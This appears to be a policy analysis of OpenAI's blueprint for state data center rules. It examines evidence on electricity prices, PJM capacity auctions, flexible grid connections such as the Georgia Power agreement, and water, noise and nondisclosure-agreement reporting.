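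The authors took no research money from the companies they discuss, though Netessine was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026. They found price increases associated with colocation centers, which rent space or equipment to other businesses, but no discernible increase from data centers belonging to large technology companies. Most of the promises to pay in full have come from large technology companies, so a binding rule would add the most protection by covering developers who have promised nothing. However, large technology companies also rent space in colocation centers, so they may have contributed to the increases found there.

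The Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, commissioned a report from the consulting firm Charles River Associates. In *Retail rate trends in the US*, DeCourcey and Saraswat (2026) compared five years of official price data by state, up to October 2025, and examined utilities' financial filings where prices had risen most. They blamed wildfire costs in California and wholesale prices in New York and New England. They argued that the timing and location of the increases did not fit the growth of data centers, except in PJM, where data centers had helped push up capacity prices.

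The report makes a good case that data centers did not cause the largest price increases. It is weaker evidence that they had no effect elsewhere, because the analysis covered the main causes of large increases and did not estimate what prices would have been without data centers. Such an analysis could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the Harvard paper. The exception is also large, since PJM serves about a fifth of the US population. The trade group's press release, Edison Electric Institute's *New Analysis Finds US Electricity Rates Have Remained Stable* (2026), leaves the exception out of its headline and says in a subheading that data centers "are not driving increases in electricity costs".

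State averages can also hide local effects. In California, *Don’t Blame the Data Centers* links new data centers to an increase of $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour in congestion costs at nearby points on the grid. Congestion costs are the extra cost of moving power through crowded lines. The main energy component of the price did not change. Utilities average congestion costs over a whole service area, so households may barely notice them.

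Most of these studies cover 2025 barely or not at all, and conditions changed that year. National retail prices rose 2.5 percent after inflation. *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) describes 2025 as a possible turning point, when data centers began to outgrow some regional grids. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a Columbia University literature review with funding from Google's charitable arm, attributes the increase to various regional factors, not growing demand alone.

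The Columbia researchers also found that inflation-adjusted prices had fallen where demand grew fastest. But Robin Millican, one of the researchers, warned that growing demand does not automatically lower prices. "It depends on supply availability, cost allocation, and tariff design," Millican wrote on LinkedIn, as quoted in Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates. Does it matter?*.

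On this evidence, data centers had a small average effect on household bills up to 2024, and researchers disagree about whether they raised or lowered them. Spare capacity probably held costs down, and there is less of it now. The strongest evidence of a large effect comes from PJM.

### PJM's capacity prices

PJM's capacity auction for the year starting in June 2025 ended at $269.92 per megawatt per day across most of the region, up from $28.92 a year earlier. The next two auctions reached the highest prices that PJM's rules allowed, $329.17 and $333.44. The capacity bought in the three auctions, held between July 2024 and December 2025, cost a total of $47.2 billion.

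Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor that PJM's market participants fund through a fee, recalculated the auctions without existing and forecast data center demand. It attributed $23.1 billion, or 49 percent of the three auctions' total, to that demand, including $9.3 billion of the first auction's $14.7 billion. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, also attributes part of the first auction's price jump to growing demand, mainly from data centers.

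The monitor's figure is an estimate of how much data centers added to the total cost of the auctions, and data centers themselves pay some of that cost. The method also removes all data centers at once, including ones that have been running for years. If they had never existed, owners might have closed more old power plants, in which case prices would have fallen by less than the monitor calculated. Utilities' own consultants still agree with the monitor that data centers contributed to the increase.

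Because PJM uses the auction to buy capacity in advance, based on forecast demand, households can also start paying for a data center's capacity before it opens. If the developer cancels after the auction, customers still have to pay for that capacity.

A large-load tariff does little about this, because a data center can meet every term of GS-5 or AEP Ohio's tariff and still raise the auction price. Better forecasts help indirectly, as in Ohio, because PJM uses utilities' forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy.

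Households' exposure to price increases in PJM's market differs by state. A utility that owns its power plants can use them to supply its own customers and buy less from the auction. Ohio, Maryland and New Jersey opened power generation to competition, so the increases reach customers there more directly. The MIT researchers also found larger price effects in states that had made this change.

Data centers also affect ordinary energy prices. In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modeled power plants hour by hour in 23 regional markets. They estimated that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025 and by 15 percent in northern Virginia. In their preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3 percent by 2028. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices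 because they also include lines, substations and other costs.

When a data center's demand requires the grid operator to turn on a costlier plant, the price of electricity rises, and the cheaper plants that were already running earn more too. Kay and colleagues found that roughly half of the increase in payments to power producers goes to these cheaper plants. That money doesn't pay for anything new, so a tariff that charges a data center for the equipment it needs doesn't cover it.

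Kay and colleagues also found that trade in power spreads the increases to regions with few data centers. A commission in Virginia can write strict terms for data centers there, but it cannot make them compensate customers in other states. Those states can do little themselves, because the data centers are not their utilities' customers.

One remedy, which the Columbia review discusses as "Bring Your Own Power", is for developers to add as much new supply as they use. If a 500-megawatt campus opens along with 500 megawatts of reliable new capacity, the balance of supply and demand stays about the same, and so should the price. The new capacity has to be ready when the campus opens, but a large power plant can take longer to build than a data center. Buying power from an existing plant does not help, because it takes away supply that other customers were using.

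Another option is for companies to cover the increases in consumer electricity prices that their data centers cause. Anthropic has promised to do this, EconoTimes reports. This goes further than paying for their own electricity and grid upgrades, but someone has to calculate the increase, and the result depends on the model they use.

PJM has since set rules for data centers. In *PJM Set Data Center Rules. Now States Must Protect Ratepayers*, written for the environmental group NRDC, Lang-Ree (2026) argues that it is now up to states to protect customers, which they can do through tariffs and by requiring new supply.

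### Can anyone measure an "additional cost"?

The phrase at the center of OpenAI's request is simple to apply when a utility builds a substation for one customer, but much harder when equipment serves many. In *Are data centers really paying their share?*, an article about a deal between Google and the utility AES Indiana, Paullin (2026) reports an expert's view that local grid projects are fairly easy to trace to a specific data center, but that it is harder to say who benefits from regional upgrades and how to divide the cost between jurisdictions.

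Who pays for a new power plant can depend on the order in which customers arrive. Suppose a utility has 300 megawatts to spare, and three data centers, A, B and C, arrive a year apart, each needing 200 megawatts. A fits within the spare capacity, but B needs more than what is left, so the utility builds a 500-megawatt plant, which also has room for C. If each customer pays only for what its own arrival made necessary, B pays for the whole plant, while A and C pay nothing. If all three share the cost, A helps pay for a plant that the utility did not need when A arrived. Both results fit the term "additional cost", and they differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

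It is also hard to know what the utility would have built anyway. If it closes an old coal plant in the same year, part of the new plant replaces the old one. The utility usually prepares the estimate, and it earns a return on what it builds, so it has a reason to favor a larger plant. Consumer advocates can challenge its figures in a rate case, but they often have much less money and data. Martucci lists utilities' profit model among the factors that complicate efforts to control speculative projects.

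Harder notes that under federal transmission rules, large power users generally do not have to pay for both their share of the existing grid and the new lines that serve them. A developer can therefore pay everything the rules require and still leave other customers with part of the cost. Whether this counts as a subsidy depends on whether one thinks new customers should pay for both.

Commissions settle these disputes with formulas that customers adapt to. Texas has divided much of the cost of its transmission system according to each large customer's use during the 15-minute period of peak grid demand in each month from June to September. A data center that predicts those four periods correctly and switches to its own generators can avoid most of the charge, even though it uses the lines all year. A 2025 state law required the Texas commission to review the method and gave it until the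 end of 2026 to change its rules.

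## Connecting data centers that can cut their electricity use

OpenAI recommends that utilities make it easier to connect campuses that can safely cut their electricity use when supply is short. An ordinary, or firm, connection entitles a customer to its full amount of power at any hour. With a flexible connection, the customer agrees to cut its use when the utility or grid operator asks.

A flexible connection can reduce how much new equipment a utility needs, whereas a large-load tariff determines who pays for it. A flexible connection could also hold down PJM's capacity price, provided PJM doesn't buy capacity at auction for the flexible part of a data center's demand.

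### Why a few hours matter

Utilities build power plants and power lines to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of the equipment is idle for the rest of the year. Suppose a utility can supply 10,000 megawatts, and demand reaches that level once a year and exceeds 9,500 megawatts for only 60 hours. A new 500-megawatt data center would fit within the existing supply for the other 8,700 hours.

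If the data center has a firm connection, the utility must add 500 megawatts of capacity to cover those 60 hours. At $2,000 per kilowatt, a gas plant of that size costs $1 billion. With a flexible connection, the data center can cut its use by the amount that other customers' demand exceeds 9,500 megawatts, so the utility does not need the plant. Even shutting down completely for all 60 hours would reduce the data center's yearly electricity use by only 0.7 percent.

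The same reasoning applies to lines and substations. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes grid planners for assuming that everything on a new site draws power at once and for counting on-site batteries as extra demand. A campus with 400 megawatts of computers and a 100-megawatt battery would count as 500 megawatts of demand. If the operator promised to discharge the battery at peak hours, the campus would need only 300 megawatts from the grid at those times.

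Developers care most about the time this could save. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, by Gillett (2026), argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty getting it to them. *Flexible Data Centers* (2025), a modeling study that used a utility's real transmission data, estimated that a 500-megawatt site could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than through the usual process. But the modeled site also supplied some of its own capacity, so the time saved was not due to flexibility alone.

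### Pausing computers, using batteries and running generators

A data center can take less power from the grid either by using less electricity or by getting some of it from another source. Both give the utility the same relief, but they affect the company and its neighbors quite differently.

The cleanest method is to do less computing. Engineers can pause training an AI model, save its progress and resume a few hours later. They can also lower the power limit on each chip, which usually cuts power by a larger percentage than it slows the work. Users' questions are harder to postpone, but a company can send them to another region if it has spare chips there. Compute Law Blog notes that there are no public figures on how much of this flexibility comes from each kind of work.

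Batteries let the computers keep running at full speed. A campus would need a 4,000 megawatt-hour battery to replace 1,000 megawatts for four hours. That would last through a summer evening but run out long before the end of a two-day cold snap. The operator also has to recharge the battery when power is not short. OpenAI says the project at Saline, Michigan, is paying for new battery storage to supplement DTE's existing supply.

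Most data centers also have diesel generators for blackouts. Running them relieves the grid without interrupting computing, but it pollutes the air near people's homes. The exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form smog on the same hot days when many grids run short of power.

Replacing 100 gigawatt-hours of a campus's grid power with diesel generation would emit roughly 70,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide. Large engines that just meet the federal Tier 2 standard, which is common for emergency generators, would also emit about 640 tons of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons. Engines that meet the stricter Tier 4 standard would emit about 67 tons of nitrogen oxides. A state that rewards flexible data centers therefore has to decide whether generator use counts as flexibility, and for which generators.

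### How much flexible demand the grid could absorb

The best-known estimate comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that cover about 95 percent of US peak demand. They added the same amount of new demand to every hour, then calculated how much of that new demand would have to stop to keep the total below the highest summer or winter demand each area had already met.

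| Share of the new customers' yearly electricity cut | New demand the grid could absorb | Average hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

Even the lowest figure equals about a tenth of the country's peak demand. Most of the cuts would be partial. At the 0.25 percent level, at least half of the new demand could keep running in 88 percent of the affected hours, and the average cut would last 1.7 hours.

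The estimate is best read as an upper limit. Norris and colleagues acknowledged that they left out transmission constraints and the time power plants need to start or change their output. They also assumed that an area that had met a certain demand once could meet it again at any hour of the same season, but utilities shut down plants for maintenance in spring and fall, and some plants break down or retire. *Flexible Data Centers* includes real transmission lines, but it models individual sites and cannot be used to correct the national total.

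The room for new demand also depends on location. At the 0.5 percent level, the Duke team found room for 8 gigawatts in the area served by Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent. OpenAI's campus in Effingham County would take 3.2 gigawatts of that. The estimate assumes new customers will cut their use as much as necessary, but OpenAI has offered to cut less than a third of its demand at the campus.

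### Trials of cutting power at data centers

Engineers have shown on a small scale that AI computers can cut their power use when a utility instructs them to. In Phoenix in 2025, the software company Emerald AI tested a cluster of 256 AI chips with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility. The company sorted computing jobs by how much delay their users could accept, then slowed or paused those that could be delayed more. The cluster used 25 percent less power for three hours during peak demand, and the jobs stayed within the agreed limits on delay.

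In September 2026, Google joined Nvidia and Emerald AI to launch a consortium for flexible data centers. Google had earlier reduced the power it used for machine learning during three grid events with a utility in Omaha, Nebraska.

The Phoenix trial supports the claim that software can separate urgent work from work that can wait, but it is weaker evidence about a whole campus. The cut OpenAI has offered in Georgia is thousands of times larger and must be available for 25 years, whatever mix of work the campus is doing at the time. Trabish (2026) reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data center companies were still looking for common operating guidelines in June 2026.

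A large cut in electricity demand can endanger the grid if it happens too fast. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared. Supply exceeded demand, and operators had to reduce generation to keep the grid stable. *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* cites a report that Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts. The word "safely" in OpenAI's recommendation is justified because a utility needs a large campus to reduce and restore its demand gradually.

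### OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power

OpenAI announced its Grid Protectors Program on November 2, 2026, three days before the blueprint. *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* describes it as a national effort to arrange cuts in electricity use at the company's future campuses. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that the program covers US campuses that OpenAI develops directly. OpenAI will negotiate with each utility over how much demand it can cut, how quickly and for how long, so the program does not set a common standard.

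The blueprint's model is the Effingham County campus, a $20 billion project. Georgia Power will deliver the electricity in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). Under a 25-year agreement, the utility can cut the campus's supply of roughly 3,200 megawatts by up to 1,000 megawatts. It expects to invest in fewer new power plants as a result.

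Cutting the full 1,000 megawatts for 100 hours a year would reduce the campus's electricity use by 100 gigawatt-hours. At full load all year, the campus would use 3.2 gigawatts for 8,760 hours, or about 28,000 gigawatt-hours, so the cut would be about 0.36 percent of its yearly electricity. That is between the two lower levels in the Duke study. Georgia Power would still have to supply the other 2,200 megawatts at the worst hour of the year.

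The number of hours is an assumption, because Georgia Power did not give a yearly limit when it announced the agreement. It also did not state how much notice it must give, what OpenAI owes if it fails to cut its use, or whether OpenAI gets a payment or discount, all of which affect the value of the promise. If the contract allowed 1,000 hours of cuts a year, they could reach 3.6 percent of the campus's annual electricity use, and Georgia Power could rely on them for much more than a few extreme days. Georgia Power also did not specify how OpenAI would make the cuts, so the announcement does not rule out diesel generators.

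In a letter to the Georgia Public Service Commission, NRDC (2026), the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy had objected that the contract was "fully redacted", so the public could not judge it. They asked the commission to publish the main terms of such contracts, including those on curtailment (cuts in electricity use). They also suggested requiring the commissioners to vote on any contract above a threshold such as 500 megawatts.

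The commission's staff approved the contract on August 26 after Georgia Power made several concessions. The utility agreed to file a public summary within ten days and to publish summaries of future contracts when it submits them for review, according to a letter from the Georgia Public Service Commission. It will also report twice a year on how its large data center customers are performing. Georgia Power (2026) filed the signed contract on August 27 and described the terms as sensitive.

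The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026) lists two financial concessions by Georgia Power. If a large customer leaves early, the utility will not try to recover the lost revenue from households and small businesses. The utility also raised the promised benefit to a typical household from $8.50 to at least $15 a month for 2029 through 2031. Bills could still rise because of fuel or storm costs. Georgia Conservation Voters, an advocacy group, said the deal might be "the cutting edge of data center regulation," but only if future commissioners enforce it in the 2028 rate case.

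That rate case will also affect how much OpenAI saves by cutting its power use. Georgia divides the cost of power plants among classes of customers according to their demand at the peak hour of each month. NRDC and its allies warn that this method could assign roughly half the cost of the campus's new generation to households. If OpenAI cut its use during those 12 hours, its share of the cost would fall further. It would be fair for OpenAI to avoid paying for plants that Georgia Power no longer needs to build, but the formula could also lower its share of the cost of plants it uses all year. Large customers in Texas have reduced their transmission charges in much the same way.

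### Compulsory cuts in Texas

Texas made some cuts compulsory in June 2025 through Senate Bill 6. Customers of 75 megawatts or more that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility reduce or disconnect their load during firm load shed, when utilities cut customers off to prevent the whole grid from collapsing. In an emergency, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, can also direct large customers with backup generators to use them or reduce demand.

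During the winter storm of February 2021, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts, and millions of homes lost power, some for days. If utilities can disconnect large data centers in a similar storm, more of the remaining power can go to homes.

The Texas rule is broader than the Georgia agreement because it covers every new customer above the threshold, including developers who would never volunteer. But it applies only in grid emergencies. Planners still have to find enough supply for these customers on an ordinary hot day, so the rule does little to reduce the number of new plants. Georgia Power expects to build less because it can call on OpenAI to use less electricity when demand is high, before an emergency begins.

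Texas also has a voluntary program under the same law, in which ERCOT pays large customers to reduce demand with at least 24 hours' notice. OpenAI's proposal resembles this program because it relies on incentives. A state could follow Texas in combining incentives with requirements, by offering payment or faster connection for regular cuts and requiring cuts by law in emergencies. Geman reports that a permitting bill in the US Senate would explicitly let states require such cuts as a condition of grid service.

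The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, has proposed another form of flexible connection. According to CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs*, large customers would get transmission service that the operator can interrupt, and a refund when it does. They would pay based on their own highest demand at any time in the billing period, so they could not avoid the charge by predicting the grid's peak hour and switching to generators then.

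### What a cut costs an AI company

Data center companies used to resist any interruption. Many promised to be available 99.999 percent of the time, a standard the industry calls "five nines," which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that another large company was still defending this standard about a year earlier, and added, "I don't think anybody's doing that now."

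The main cost of cutting electricity use is idle equipment, because AI chips cost far more than the electricity they use. If a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $40 billion and lasts five years, it costs $8 billion a year, or about $913 per megawatt-hour. Leaving it idle for 100 hours would waste about $91 million.

A new 1,000-megawatt gas plant at $2,000 per kilowatt would cost $2 billion. With depreciation over 30 years and an 8 percent return, customers would owe about $227 million in the first year. On these assumptions, pausing the computers is cheaper than building the plant as long as the cuts total less than about 250 hours a year. Above that, the company would do better to pay for a plant or a battery.

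A developer that gets connected sooner has even more reason to accept the cuts. A campus that opens three years earlier gains about 26,000 hours of operation, while cuts of 100 hours a year over a 25-year contract would total 2,500 hours. Utilities may therefore not need to offer much money on top of a faster connection.

### Whether the cut will happen in an emergency

If Georgia Power builds 1,000 megawatts less because of the agreement and OpenAI then fails to cut its use, other customers could lose power. The risk is greatest in a long cold spell, when batteries run down and generators may fail to start. OpenAI might also be reluctant to cut its use if the campus is by then mainly answering requests from users, perhaps including hospitals and emergency services.

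A penalty works only if it costs the company more than the computing it would lose. In the example above, a penalty of $500 per megawatt-hour would be too low, because OpenAI would lose $913 by complying. Georgia Power is partly protected because it can reduce the delivery without waiting for OpenAI to act. A utility can also schedule yearly tests and check the results on its own meter, so it learns whether a campus can reduce its use before anyone's heating depends on it.

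### Demand that arrives before supply

In a filing to FERC, OpenAI warned that the United States risks losing its advantage in AI if large customers have to wait many years to connect to the grid. Flexible connections would shorten the wait, but they would also let data centers start using power before utilities have built more supply. Supply is already tight in PJM's territory, and Roberts (2026), in *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way*, calls grids like PJM's "basically maxed out."

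A flexible data center avoids adding to demand when the grid is most strained, but it still buys power the rest of the time, so it can raise ordinary energy prices. Kay and colleagues found this effect across the country. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI accepts that flexibility cannot replace investment in new energy supply and transmission.

Each new flexible customer also leaves less spare grid capacity for the next one. In the invented example at the start of this section, one 500-megawatt data center had to cut its use only when other demand exceeded 9,500 megawatts. If a second one connects on the same terms, the two must start cutting when other demand exceeds 9,000 megawatts, which might happen for 300 hours a year instead of 60. The Duke figures show the same pattern nationally, with four times the cuts making room for only two-thirds more new demand.

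When several data centers in an area agree to cut their electricity use, the first could face more cuts each time another one connects. A utility can prevent this by limiting how much flexible demand it accepts in each area until new plants and lines are ready. A contract that caps the hours of cuts would also protect the first data center, but the utility would then have to find the remaining cuts elsewhere.

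## Water, noise and confidentiality agreements

OpenAI also wants states to make developers publicly report their water use, electricity use and noise, and to let developers require NDAs from officials only in narrow cases.

Neither Deutscher nor Sataua mentions how often developers would have to report, whether the figures would cover each site, who would check them, or what the penalty would be for a false or missing report. OpenAI has been more specific about two of its own projects. In Pike County, Ohio, it plans to publish water and energy use once a year, and in Effingham County, Georgia, it promises a yearly public audit by an independent firm. A state that wants useful figures from every developer would have to write such details into the law and define there what to measure.

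### What a water figure includes

Many data centers get rid of heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. Each gallon that evaporates carries away about 2.55 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a campus that sheds 100 megawatts of heat this way evaporates about 940,000 gallons a day, roughly what 3,100 homes use in total.

The campus has to take in more water than it evaporates, because evaporation leaves minerals behind and operators drain some of the remaining water into the sewer before the buildup damages the equipment. If they drain a quarter of what they take in, the campus consumes 940,000 gallons a day but withdraws 1.25 million, all of which the town's treatment plant has to supply. If a law required developers to report only consumption, their reports would understate the demand on the plant by a quarter.

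Power plants use water too. A gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 200 gallons for each megawatt-hour it generates, so supplying 100 megawatts for a day would take another 480,000 gallons, perhaps from a river in another county. Wind and solar farms use almost none. Residents near the campus mainly need the on-site figure, but a state planning its water supply needs both.

Yearly totals can hide a summer shortage. Suppose a campus reports using 180 million gallons of water a year, an average of about 490,000 a day. If it cools with outside air for most of the year and evaporates water on only 120 days, it needs 1.5 million gallons on each of those days. Suppose also that the local town can treat 5 million gallons a day and its residents use 4 million a day in July. Based on the yearly average, the town would appear to have enough water, but it would be half a million gallons short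 each day in July.

Monthly figures would reveal most of this problem. According to the AI Now Institute, California's AB 1577 would require data centers to report their water use, total energy use, waste heat and on-site electricity generation every month as a condition of their permits. Without the requirement to report on-site generation, a campus with its own gas turbines could report only the power it buys, making its energy use look much smaller than it is.

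For electricity, a report also needs the peak rate of use, since that determines how much equipment the utility builds. Florida's new data center law already has a usable definition of a large customer's peak, which is the highest average rate of use over any 15 minutes at a single location, according to Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484 revisions to regulations of large scale data centers*.

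Developers sometimes object that detailed figures would help their competitors. Collins, in *The Data Center Industry Needs Its Own FracFocus-Style Transparency Initiative*, proposes a public registry meant to avoid this, modeled on the one where oil and gas companies list the chemicals they use in fracking. Each data center would publish its monthly electricity use, water withdrawals and consumption, water source and type of cooling. It would not have to reveal its customers, how many chips it has or how heavily they are used. A rival could still estimate a site's computing capacity from its electricity use, but it could often do that already from the size of the substation.

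### Cooling with water or with electricity

In January 2026, OpenAI said it would prioritize closed-loop or low-water cooling. Residents can't tell from the term "closed-loop" alone how much water a campus will need, because that also depends on how the heat leaves the building. A closed loop recirculates the same liquid past the chips, so the loop itself needs little new water after the first filling. But if the loop passes its heat to a cooling tower, the campus still evaporates water. Avoiding that requires dry coolers, which blow air over pipes like a car radiator, and often chillers for hot days. Both use more electricity than a cooling tower.

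Suppose the 100-megawatt campus switches from cooling towers to dry coolers and chillers that need an extra 10 megawatts on average. The site saves 940,000 gallons of water a day. Gas plants evaporate 48,000 gallons more a day to supply the extra electricity, so the net saving is 892,000 gallons a day. But the additional electricity is about as much as 8,300 homes use.

The choice of cooling system also affects the grid. Chillers use the most power on the hottest afternoons, when utilities have the least to spare, so a dry-cooled campus may need more grid capacity than one with cooling towers. Cooling towers need the most water on those same afternoons, often when rivers are low. Dry cooling makes sense in a dry region with plenty of power, while towers might be better in a wet region with a strained grid.

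Operators can also combine dry coolers with cooling towers. In 2016, a federal energy laboratory in Golden, Colorado, added a dry cooler to a supercomputer center that had relied on cooling towers. It used the dry cooler in cool weather and the towers in hot weather. The center saved about 1.16 million gallons in the first year, roughly half of its water use, while cooling and other overhead still added only about 3 percent to the computers' electricity use. The result is encouraging, but the center used only about one megawatt, and Colorado has many more cool hours than Georgia or Texas.

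OpenAI has not published comparable figures for its own sites. The company said the water its facilities require "should be a fraction" of a community's total use, Republic World (2026) reported, but it did not say how much each site would use. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Because "a fraction" could describe a share that large, a town would need the number of gallons to judge such a promise.

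### Noise at the property line and indoors

Cooling fans make most of a data center's constant noise, and backup generators add to it during tests and power cuts. Local rules often set limits in A-weighted decibels (dBA) at the property line. A-weighting gives less weight to low-pitched sounds because people's ears are less sensitive to them.

That adjustment can hide the hum that neighbors complain about. At 63 hertz, A-weighting subtracts about 26 decibels, so a 70-decibel hum counts as only 44 dBA, which would meet many night-time limits. C-weighting, another standard scale, subtracts less than one decibel at that pitch. Walls and windows also block high-pitched sounds better than low ones, so the hum can stand out more in a bedroom than it does outside. A report would show this if it gave both A- and C-weighted levels and included some readings taken inside homes at night.

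When noise is measured also matters, because developers build large campuses in phases. If a site grows from one building to eight equally loud ones at a similar distance from a house, the noise there rises by about 9 decibels, and most people hear a 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness. A noise study before construction can only predict that level. Sataua reports that OpenAI's compact includes independent noise studies. A state rule would also need to require measurements after each phase opens.

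### How common confidentiality agreements are

In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had an NDA, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*. The institute is critical of the industry, but it took the count from an April 2025 article by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby in the *Virginia Mercury*. The count shows that NDAs are routine in the state with the most data centers, but it doesn't show how much each one concealed or for how long.

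Wisconsin Public Radio, citing Wisconsin Watch, reports that developers used nondisclosure agreements for four of Wisconsin's seven major data center projects, and that some officials knew about the plans more than a year before the public did. In Port Washington, critics accused the mayor of failing to inform residents properly about a $15 billion campus and tried unsuccessfully to recall him.

Commissioners in St. Louis County, Minnesota, signed nondisclosure agreements with Google. Commissioner Ashley Grimm testified to state legislators that the agreements gave the company "up to five years to build relationships and lobby" without the public present. Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving* reports that Grimm had not seen anything damage trust in the county as fast.

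### The case for secrecy

Developers give three main reasons for confidentiality: land prices, competition and security.

A developer may need to buy land from many owners, and the last ones to sell can demand far more if they learn that a technology company is buying. Suppose a campus needs ten 100-acre farms at $20,000 an acre, for a total of $20 million. If the last owner finds out and asks for five times the price, the total rises to $28 million. The extra $8 million would be a serious cost for a small developer, but it is 0.04 percent of the $20 billion that OpenAI's Effingham County campus will cost. An official who signs an NDA to prevent such price increases is also helping the company pay less to constituents who own the land.

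The argument from competition is stronger in the early stages. A rival that learns of a site can ask for the same utility's spare power, or work out when the company expects to have more computing capacity. Local governments compete too. The Florida Association of Counties' *SB 484* (2026) warned that a ban on NDAs could affect how counties negotiate with companies they are trying to attract and how they handle confidential business information.

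Security is a good reason to withhold some documents, such as drawings that show where the power and data cables enter a building, but a poor reason to withhold how many gallons of water a campus will use in August.

These reasons also weaken once the developer has options on the land and a place in the utility's queue, because disclosure can then do it much less harm. Residents need the information before officials vote on rezoning or tax breaks. In Pluribus News' *Consumer advocate urges states to ban NDAs in data center deals*, Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, objects that NDAs bind officials "to not tell their constituents really important details". He wants states and local governments to prohibit NDAs so that people can judge a project on its merits.

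Under a compromise in Pima County, Arizona, the county's NDAs expire 90 days before any vote by a county body, and the county must then disclose all the details. A developer can buy land and negotiate quietly, but residents get three months to read the plans, hire an expert or organize.

### State bills and their exceptions

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against data center nondisclosure agreements by August 21, 2026, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). The table shows where some of the bills stood.

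| State | What the bill would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Michigan, Indiana, Illinois | Ban NDAs in economic development projects | Not passed by August 21 |
| California (AB 1577) | Require monthly reports on water and energy | Not passed by August 21 |
| Minnesota (HF 4077, SF 4379) | Ban local officials' NDAs on land and economic development projects, including data centers | Not passed by August 21 |
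| Wisconsin (AB 1036) | Ban NDAs meant to conceal information about a data center | In committee in February; not passed by August 21 |
| Florida (SB 484) | Originally, ban data center NDAs | Signed in May without the ban |

Most of these states end their two-year legislative sessions by January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then expire. Sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and OpenAI published the blueprint in time to influence the new versions.

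Florida came close to a full ban on confidentiality agreements for data center proposals. An earlier version of the bill, the Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), would have voided existing agreements and allowed civil penalties, and it defined "agency" broadly enough to include individual public employees. The House then amended the bill to let local governments keep a proposal secret for up to 12 months, and the Senate accepted the change by 31 votes to 6, according to Ground News' *Legislature approves regulatory framework for data centers*. Senators said they would caution local officials against signing such agreements, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. The final law still requires data centers to pay their own utility costs, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). That requirement is one of OpenAI's main requests.

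Unlike Florida's exception, which depends on time, OpenAI's depends on the type of information. Deutscher does not report the exact exceptions OpenAI wants in state law, but they are likely to resemble those in the company's own NDA promise, which still protects security information, trade secrets and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information".

The last category is broad. Suppose a developer signs an NDA in January and the council votes on its rezoning in December. Under Florida's law, the NDA could keep the planned water use secret until after the vote. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer would have to argue that its water use is competitively sensitive, but if it succeeded, the figure could stay secret for years. In Oregon, a lawsuit over records of Google's water use centered on a similar claim that the figures were trade secrets.

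A state could close the gap by listing what developers may never keep secret. The AI Now Institute suggests including water and energy use, noise studies, the names of all the companies involved and the value of tax breaks. OpenAI's exception would still protect building plans and chip designs, and residents would get the information that affects them.

Lawmakers also have to decide whom the limit on NDAs should cover. A rule that stops developers from requiring NDAs would still let officials sign them voluntarily, and a town competing with its neighbors for a campus might do so. Minnesota's HF 4077 and SF 4379 avoid this by prohibiting local officials from signing NDAs. The bills also cover land and economic development projects in general, according to LexisNexis' *Data centers become public enemy no 1 for some states*, so a developer could not escape them by calling a data center a warehouse.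 The title of the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4548* (2026) mentions only local elected officials, and a law limited to them could leave an appointed city manager free to sign.

Even under a complete ban on NDAs, officials could still choose to say nothing, and a state's public records law might let them withhold a company's documents. Tech Policy Press' *Data center discontent drives state legislation surge* reports that some of the 2026 bills therefore combine limits on NDAs with a requirement to collect specific data. OpenAI's two requests would work best together for the same reason, provided developers had to publish their expected water use and noise before the vote and the measured figures afterward.

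### Reporting where no limit on use exists

Reporting water use does not by itself stop a campus from depleting an aquifer. Suppose rain replenishes a town's aquifer by 3 million gallons a day and residents use 2.5 million. A campus opens using 400,000 gallons a day and grows until it uses 1.5 million. Monthly reports would show residents that they and the campus were drawing a million gallons a day more than the rain replaces. But if the campus had a permit for 2 million gallons a day, the town could do little except ask it to use less.

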